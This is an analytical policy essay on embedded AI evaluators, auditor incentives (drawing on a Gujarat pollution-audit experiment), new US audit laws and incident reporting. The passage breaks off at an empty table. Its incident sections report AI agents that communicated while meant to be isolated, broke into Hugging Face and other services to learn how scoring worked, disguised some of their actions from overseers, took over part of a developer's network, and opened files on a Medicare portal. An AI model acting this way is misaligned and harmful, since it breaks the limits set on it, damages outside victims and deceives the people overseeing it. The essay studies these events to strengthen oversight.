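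Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their work, but they may challenge the redactions publicly. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. When Anthropic announced the system, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

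Anthropic can block a report by SecureBio but not one by METR, so an outsider needs to know an evaluator's tier before drawing any conclusion from the lack of a report.

Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team signed binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team can't ask those colleagues to check its reasoning against the evidence.

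### What staff may say and evaluators may repeat

OpenAI's restrictions on conversations could limit what Apollo finds. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, if an engineer who isn't on the list knew that a monitor was off for a week during training, she couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI learning that she had made contact. She might also remember that two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October believed they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, though OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

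Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also said none of OpenAI's four evaluators could read its internal Slack. The engineer might have mentioned the monitor there without thinking it needed reporting.

Even when Apollo can speak to an OpenAI employee, it can publish what it hears only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because one engineer may be mistaken or guessing, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a remark in a meeting does not.

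But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over which of its employees' statements the public hears. If the engineer were on the approved list and told Apollo about the monitor, OpenAI could still decline to attest to what the engineer said. Apollo could then search the monitoring records for the missing week and use them as evidence. If those records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited its conclusions. The attestation rule therefore restricts Apollo more when Apollo has less direct access to evidence.

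### Redactions and internal models

Anthropic can redact only material in narrow categories set in advance, whereas OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". The latter category could cover most of the evidence, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

Narrow categories can also remove a great deal if they cover the most important evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study did.

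Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but a further restriction allows it to publish results only on released models. If the internal model deceived its users in one test out of five and the released model did so in one out of a hundred, the public would see only the second result. Yet Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst dangers may arise before release. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but it could do so by withholding a model's name and abilities while still letting Transluce publish a serious safety finding.

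Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take disputes directly to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them. This makes it harder for managers to hide a bad result from the board, but the public still can't see the result or judge how the committee responds to it.

All three agreements in the table let evaluators describe at least some of the limits on their work. Transluce will follow the AEF-1 standard and report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo calls its version "meta-transparency" rights. METR can say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they removed. Readers can then give less weight to conclusions weakened by missing evidence, but they still can't tell what that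 evidence would have shown.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he responded to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners by noting that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while it also designs its own tests.

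The volume of records supports him. Six people working eight hours a day and spending five minutes on each transcript would need about 245 working days to read the roughly 141,000 that Anthropic searched after the Hugging Face incident. They could use AI to search the records, but this has already caused problems. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated OpenAI in the summer, said their analysis agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

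Six people can still do useful work without reading everything if they choose their own targets. They might follow one incident from the first alert to the final decision, or check whether the company's monitors cover a particular group of users. But if they find no problems in those two places, they have learned little about the rest of the company. Krell suggests that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable.

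Anthropic's criteria for outside evaluators barely address this problem. According to Infobae, the company requires expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These criteria match several of the ASPIRE requirements but omit the one for resources.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce, one of OpenAI's chosen evaluators, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, which is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not met the pledge, but praised its choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced it to admit them.

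OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

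Starting small is reasonable when a mistake could expose valuable secrets. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had offered METR a month earlier. Altman's promise of employee-like access also did not depend on anyone writing a standard first. OpenAI could have called these agreements a first step towards that promise and said when it expected to fulfil it.

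By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing over the scope of Apollo's assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI staff member said the part Meinke referred to was the full training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next.

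Both descriptions could be true, because a full training run could show a lot about whether training rewards a model for working against the company, but little about whether other models have already tried to do so in internal use. Apollo planned to examine both questions. Nightingale warned that its access was so limited that it might not reach a definitive conclusion on its assignment.

The dispute also shows why evaluators need the right to describe the limits of their work. Apollo could complain publicly within three weeks of the announcement, long before its four months ended. If Apollo had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken its final report for a much broader assessment. Transluce's findings will also take time, since its six-week pilot was due to start in early December.

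Google, Meta and xAI took on a looser commitment when they signed the White House Accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. A visiting evaluator could fulfill that pledge. Google and Meta had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, along with information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to run periodically instead of waiting for public releases, so evaluators based outside the companies can also examine models before release.

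## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditors

Anthropic picked METR, and OpenAI picked its four evaluators. Companies in other industries also choose their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounting, food safety, timber and carbon offsets among the markets where the audited company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and receives the report. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to go easy on the client.

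### When softening a report pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault at an AI developer and can either report it plainly or tone it down. An honest report loses the client with probability *q*, and with the client go future fees worth *F*. Someone catches a false report with probability *d*, and the auditor then suffers a penalty *L*, which includes fines, a lost licence and other clients who leave. An auditor who cares only about money gains by softening the report when

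*q* × *F* > *d* × *L*

In a hypothetical case, an honest report has an even chance of losing the client (*q* = 0.5), the future fees are worth $5 million, one false report in twenty is detected (*d* = 0.05), and the penalty is $20 million. Honesty then costs the auditor an expected $2.5 million, while softening the report costs an expected $1 million. The auditor is $1.5 million better off on average by softening, even though the penalty is four times the fees. To remove this incentive, a regulator would have to raise the penalty above $50 million or detect more than one false report in eight.

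Random assignment changes the other side of the inequality. If a public body decides who audits whom, the client can't dismiss an auditor for an honest report, so *q* falls to roughly zero and even an expected penalty of $1 million is enough to keep the auditor honest. The client could still offer a bribe, though, and one over $1 million would outweigh the expected penalty.

Re-checking audits makes the bribe more expensive. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always notices a softened report, the probability of detection, *d*, rises to 0.24 (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) and the expected penalty rises to $4.8 million. If the second team notices only half of the softened reports it re-checks, the expected penalty is $2.9 million. That is only slightly more than the $2.5 million at stake when clients choose their own auditors, so weak re-checks need to be combined with random assignment.

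### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The system had many of the safeguards that legislators now want for AI auditors. The state's pollution regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

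But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than it cost to take and analyse the required samples, so auditors often did not take them all. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

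With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues tried a different arrangement on the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
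- Engineering colleges that never competed for these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to draw attention than a perfect result. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

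In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new payment rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. Some researchers had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, but that would not by itself explain why the same firms reported differently under the two sets of rules.

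The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee and carry on as before if nobody re-checked their work, and if re-checks were the only change, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get rehired. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped.

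Pollution is much easier to re-check than AI risk. A second team can measure the same outlet with the same instrument a few days later. A second team could also repeat an AI auditor's check of release records or access logs. But no such test can settle how likely a company is to lose control of a model, so paying auditors for matching a second team's estimate would reward them for guessing what that team will say.

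Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, so plants had good reason to care about an honest report. Few AI regulators have comparable powers, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Their evidence is still directly relevant to AI laws, because it shows that certification, limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing a licence failed to keep auditors honest while clients chose and paid them.

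### Enron, the rating agencies and the audit regulator

Policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that customers abandoned Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. The loss *L* in the inequality was the whole firm, and even that wasn't a sufficient deterrent. Perhaps the people on the Enron account thought detection was unlikely, or perhaps they stood to gain personally from the account while their colleagues shared the loss.

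According to Scholl, governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they worry that too few would be left. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined $745,000. In the invented example, a fine of that size would not deter an auditor from softening its report, even if the auditor were certain to be caught.

Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to grade the packages. If someone at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The penalties for bad ratings were small and years away, while an agency that refused the business would have lost market share immediately. Delay makes a penalty much weaker, because at a discount rate of 10%, a $20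 million penalty due in ten years is equivalent to paying about $7.7 million today.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that business interests affected credit ratings. One compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The other study found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

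After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This private, nonprofit body decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. The act also restricted what else an auditor could sell to a company it audits. These reforms made misconduct more likely to be caught and more heavily punished, but companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

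### California's registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 sets the rules for working as an AI auditor, and SB 813 creates a higher, optional credential. Neither law requires any developer to have an audit.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer has followed SB 53 would count, but METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research probably would not, because no California law limits that speedup.

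A registered auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, other than a reasonable fee for the audit. It may not audit its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had a material role at the client in the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they may apply as soon as it ends.

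AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the client a report that includes the evidence for the results, the gaps in the auditor's access and whether the client followed its own safety rules. The bill does not require anyone to send this report to the state or publish it. But the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, which would help anyone who later investigated a suspicious result.

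The agency can investigate an auditor after someone complains, and staff at audit firms may file complaints without retaliation. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General and, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the violation, remove the auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants may instead follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

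SB 813 lets the agency designate an auditor as an Independent Verification Organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the criteria, which include technical staff, management of conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control. An IVO must report each year on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation or lapses in cybersecurity.

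An IVO may charge the client market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. This stops a client from paying for one favourable report, but it doesn't protect *F*, next year's fees, which the client can still give to another auditor. The two laws raise *L*, because an auditor can now lose a registration or a credential, but they don't provide for random re-checks, so *d* depends largely on complaints. California's system is therefore close to the one that failed in Gujarat.

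On 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose recitals mention AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The order moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from the start of 2028 to 1 May 2027. Mondaq reports that it also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the registry, more than a year earlier than AB 1405 requires.

The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on tougher laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the options. California could require frontier developers to have an IVO on site, get outside verification of their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and build an emergency shut-off that an IVO would keep testing. It could also widen its definition of a critical safety incident. The order itself imposes none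 of these measures on developers. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* confirms this for the shut-off.

A permanent IVO on site would see far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but it might also depend on a single developer for most of its income. If the developer could still choose a different IVO when the contract ended, the conflict of interest could be worse than in an ordinary audit.

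### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the Illinois bill's terms. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. It must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

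The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency may see the reports, and the developer must publish a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Similarly, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required an annual outside audit of large developers and sent the results to the state's Attorney General.

The Illinois rules are stronger than California's because large developers cannot decline an audit, and the findings go to officials who can ask questions. But each developer still hires its own auditor and, as under SB 53, writes the safety framework that the auditor checks.

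In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have sponsored the FRONTIER Act. An independent organisation would have to find a company's safety protocols rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An auditor could therefore fail a company that followed its own policy perfectly if the policy was too weak. OpenAI backed the audit requirement in September 2026 but did not endorse the whole bill. Despite support from both parties, the bill's prospects were poor because President Trump had rejected calls for new AI regulation.

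The same two sponsors had circulated a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Under that draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and receive their audit results. The table compares the draft with the state laws.

| | California (AB 1405 and SB 813) | Illinois (SB 315) | Federal discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Every year from 2028 for large developers | Twice a year for large developers |
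| Who hires the auditor? | The client | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| What does the auditor judge? | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the law; internal controls | Compliance; whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Who gets the findings? | The client | State officials; the public gets a summary | The federal center; the public gets combined findings |
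| What controls the auditor? | Registration, with removal for violations; optional IVO status | Disclosure of conflicts; a signed report | A licence, which the center can suspend or revoke |

All of these designs let the company choose its auditor. That was the first thing Duflo and colleagues changed in Gujarat.

### Regulatory markets and the race to the cheapest auditor

IVOs resemble a 2023 proposal for regulatory markets by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under it, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check that developers achieve them. The organisations compete for developers' business, and one that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the organisations could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client.

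Suppose the government decided that no model may give a beginner substantial help with making a dangerous virus. One organisation might test this with written questions, and another with laboratory trials like the one in Boston. The government would only have to judge whether these methods worked, and competition would encourage both organisations to find better or cheaper methods. This approach is attractive because the field changes too quickly for detailed rules.

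Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Scholl quotes him arguing that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk the public should bear, and specialists would assess the risk a model poses. Scholl calls this insulation fanciful, pointing out that vaccines have become a political issue even though they are safe.

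Freedman is right that elected officials and technical specialists should do different jobs, but METR's dispute with Anthropic shows why those jobs are hard to separate in practice. Part of the difficulty was how to interpret the danger threshold. An IVO would have to settle many such questions, and its answers would partly determine how much risk the public bears.

Scholl's more serious objection is that IVOs would enforce only the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and cost, because "Anything else is bad business." Competition normally rewards quality when the buyer wants it. Building buyers want strict fire codes because they don't want their own building to burn down. But AI customers may prefer a lenient auditor, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

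Auditors in Gujarat charged less than an honest audit cost, as he predicts. But frontier developers are much richer than small textile factories. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that a basic audit would cost at most $600,000. If a new product earns $10 million a week, a developer would gain more from an audit that finished a week sooner than from a free one. So competition would probably favour the quickest and most lenient auditors over the cheapest.

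Companies are more likely to look for a lenient auditor when audits are compulsory. A company that volunteers for an audit in California may want one that sceptical customers will believe. Illinois also makes companies buy an audit when they don't want that, so they have a reason to look for an easy one.

Random assignment would stop clients from shopping around for auditors, but Scholl argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of measuring AI safety. He is too pessimistic, because the Gujarat scheme assigned auditors at random and still paid the more accurate ones more. A regulator could give more work to auditors whose findings hold up when re-checked, so that they competed on accuracy instead of on pleasing clients. This approach would work for security and record-keeping, where a second team can establish who was right. Regulators would have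 no reliable way to rank auditors who assess the risk of losing control of AI, and would have to assign them without one.

### Legal protection for audited companies

If audits are voluntary, companies need a reason to have one. Early drafts of SB 813 offered them protection from lawsuits. That protection shrank as the bill progressed, which matters to anyone injured by an AI model.

Suppose a man loses his savings because a certified AI system damaged his company's computers, and he sues the developer. Under an early draft, certification would have been an affirmative defence, so the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that the system was certified at the time. A later draft created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the man proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed the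 state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," his case. The developer can cite the audit, and the man can argue that the auditor missed the problem. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but says it may lead courts to treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The final wording is safer than either draft because strong protection makes a certificate more valuable regardless of whether the audit was any good. Developers would pay more for one, the fees at stake in *F* would rise, and the injured would bear the losses from a lenient audit. But the final wording also gives companies less reason to volunteer, which is an argument for stronger protection. A developer that opens its records to an auditor creates documents that a plaintiff could use against it, so without some benefit in return it may prefer not to look for problems.

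### Other ways to pay

A central fund, as in Gujarat, would weaken the link between an auditor's income and any one client. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators to keep them financially independent of any given developer. It also wanted a law requiring large developers to engage a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year into a fund managed by a regulator, an auditor who upset one of them would lose no income, provided that contributions were compulsory. If contributions were voluntary, an offended developer could stop paying, and several acting together could threaten the whole fund.

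Government funding keeps auditors from depending on the companies they audit, but makes them depend on a budget that politicians can cut. Investors or large customers could hire the auditor instead, as investors have done with a credit rating agency. They would want to know about faults that could cost them money, but they might care less about harm to everyone else. New York's attorney general tried a more modest change in 2008, when the rating agencies agreed to require payment upfront. This protects the current fee, but the client can still hire a different agency next time.

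An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Anthropic planned for nonprofits such as METR to use their own funds, but Anthropic still decides whether METR may come back. For a research organisation, access to frontier models can be worth more than a fee, so *F* can also stand for that access. Changing who pays is therefore not enough. The auditor also needs a legal right to the evidence, as it will have in Illinois, and the company must not be able to replace it for being too critical.

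### Whether there are enough auditors

In opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups told legislators that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for such complex work. The bill was partly an attempt to supply such rules, but its opponents were right that a law can require more audits than anyone can competently perform.

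Audits need fairly few people. Apollo planned to put six people into OpenAI for four months. If ten developers each needed such a team once a year, the work would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time. Audits twice a year, as in the federal draft, would take 40 people. People with the right expertise are hard to find because developers want to hire them too. A strict ban on moving between developers and auditors would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know enough to do the job.

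Accounting firms could fill part of the gap, and AB 1405 makes it easy for them to participate. They have trained staff and experience checking records, so they could confirm whether a company followed its release procedure. They would need outside specialists to judge whether the procedure was safe.

A shortage of auditors has opposing effects on their incentives. A developer with few alternatives is less able to dismiss a critical auditor, which lowers *q*. But a regulator may hesitate to strike off one of only three competent firms, as governments have hesitated with large accounting firms, which lowers *L*. Random assignment among so few firms would also give each firm access to the secrets of several rival developers.

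Re-checking audits would be easier to arrange, because a single capable body could do it for the whole industry. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the auditors' readings could be trusted partly because they never competed with the auditors for the plants' business. A government tester such as the UK's AI Security Institute could do this for AI, since it doesn't sell audits to developers. It would need the legal power to repeat an audit without the developer's permission.

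## Reporting and investigating incidents

Auditors and evaluators try to find faults before those faults do harm. Once a model has done something it shouldn't, outsiders depend on the developer to notice, realise that the event matters, tell the authorities and the victims, investigate, and publish what it learns, and information can be lost at every step.

### How information goes missing

Developers can miss an incident because they keep far more records than anyone can read. By October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

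Staff may also see an incident without recognising it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took down an internal software service. The leaders who handled the response did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. Their security team fixed the security holes it had found and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The tests then resumed, and within a week agents were attacking Hugging Face.

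The developer then has to decide whether the law requires a report, and whom else to tell. Victims often can't find out on their own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that a breach of a government website might not have come to light if OpenAI hadn't written to the agency. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

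When an investigation starts, the company usually holds the evidence and decides who may see it. It can also redact the findings before the public reads them.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Both laws define these as one of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result;
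- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these could cover a near miss. The EU's AI Act uses a broader category, the "serious incident", and its Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. The table's sources are Counsel Stack, a legal database, for California's reporting rules, the New York State Senate for New York's, and the EU's own texts for the EU's.

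| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four events above | The four events above | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
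| Start of the clock | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public gets | An anonymised yearly report from 2027 | An anonymised yearly report from 2028 | No routine publication |

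If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 does not define "discover", and Mondaq advises companies to settle on a definition themselves. The definition could move the reporting deadline by weeks. If OpenAI "discovered" its agents' behaviour when one team saw it in late May, a 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June. If OpenAI discovered it only on 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face, the deadline would have been 4 August. New York's wording leaves less room for delay, because a developer can't put off the deadline by declining to reach a formal conclusion.

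A report under either state law needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report, but the reporting rules don't empower the Office to demand the underlying records. Public-records law doesn't cover the reports, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. The first yearly summary for legislators is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Neither state's reporting rules require the developer to tell the victim.

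California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is less than OpenAI was spending every two days on its search for past incidents.

### The disclosure of the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that a system of autonomous agents had broken in, but it did not know which model had powered them (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. OpenAI connected the alert to the breach the next day, and on 21 July it notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement.

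In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The statement gave few details, and outsiders soon asked for more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes one of them, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that the industry should learn from the incident "rather than blowing past it".

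On 28 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own update that day had seven bullet points. In it, OpenAI disclosed that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

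Two days from alert to announcement is fast, and it was reasonable to publish preliminary facts first. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, so OpenAI was deciding only whether to identify itself. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, alleging among other things that the company's lack of transparency had hidden the full extent of its violations, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

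### What METR's investigators could check

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The three investigators had seven questions to answer, including one added at OpenAI's request. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

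OpenAI eventually gave the investigators about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and more than 70,000 of the messages and files that agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions. During their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back, and they substantially revised their report. If OpenAI had held them to the two days originally planned, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts.

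They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's first statement said they were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case it found was a small experiment, but it could not rule out subtler tampering with the evidence.

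OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network. The investigators also agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. These questions matter most for preventing another incident. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and they did not check it.

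OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. To their credit, the investigators disclosed in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions.

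### The breaches Anthropic found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic announced its first three breaches. They had occurred during badly configured evaluations and dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so at least 91 days passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. Anthropic noticed the breaches sooner because OpenAI had published its disclosure, from which Anthropic learned what to look for. A reporting deadline would not have sped up that discovery, and a confidential report from OpenAI to a state office would have done so only if the office had warned other developers.

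### The Medicare portal

The search that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face breach uncovered another breach, this one in Australia. On 18 June, an internal agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
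|---|---|---|
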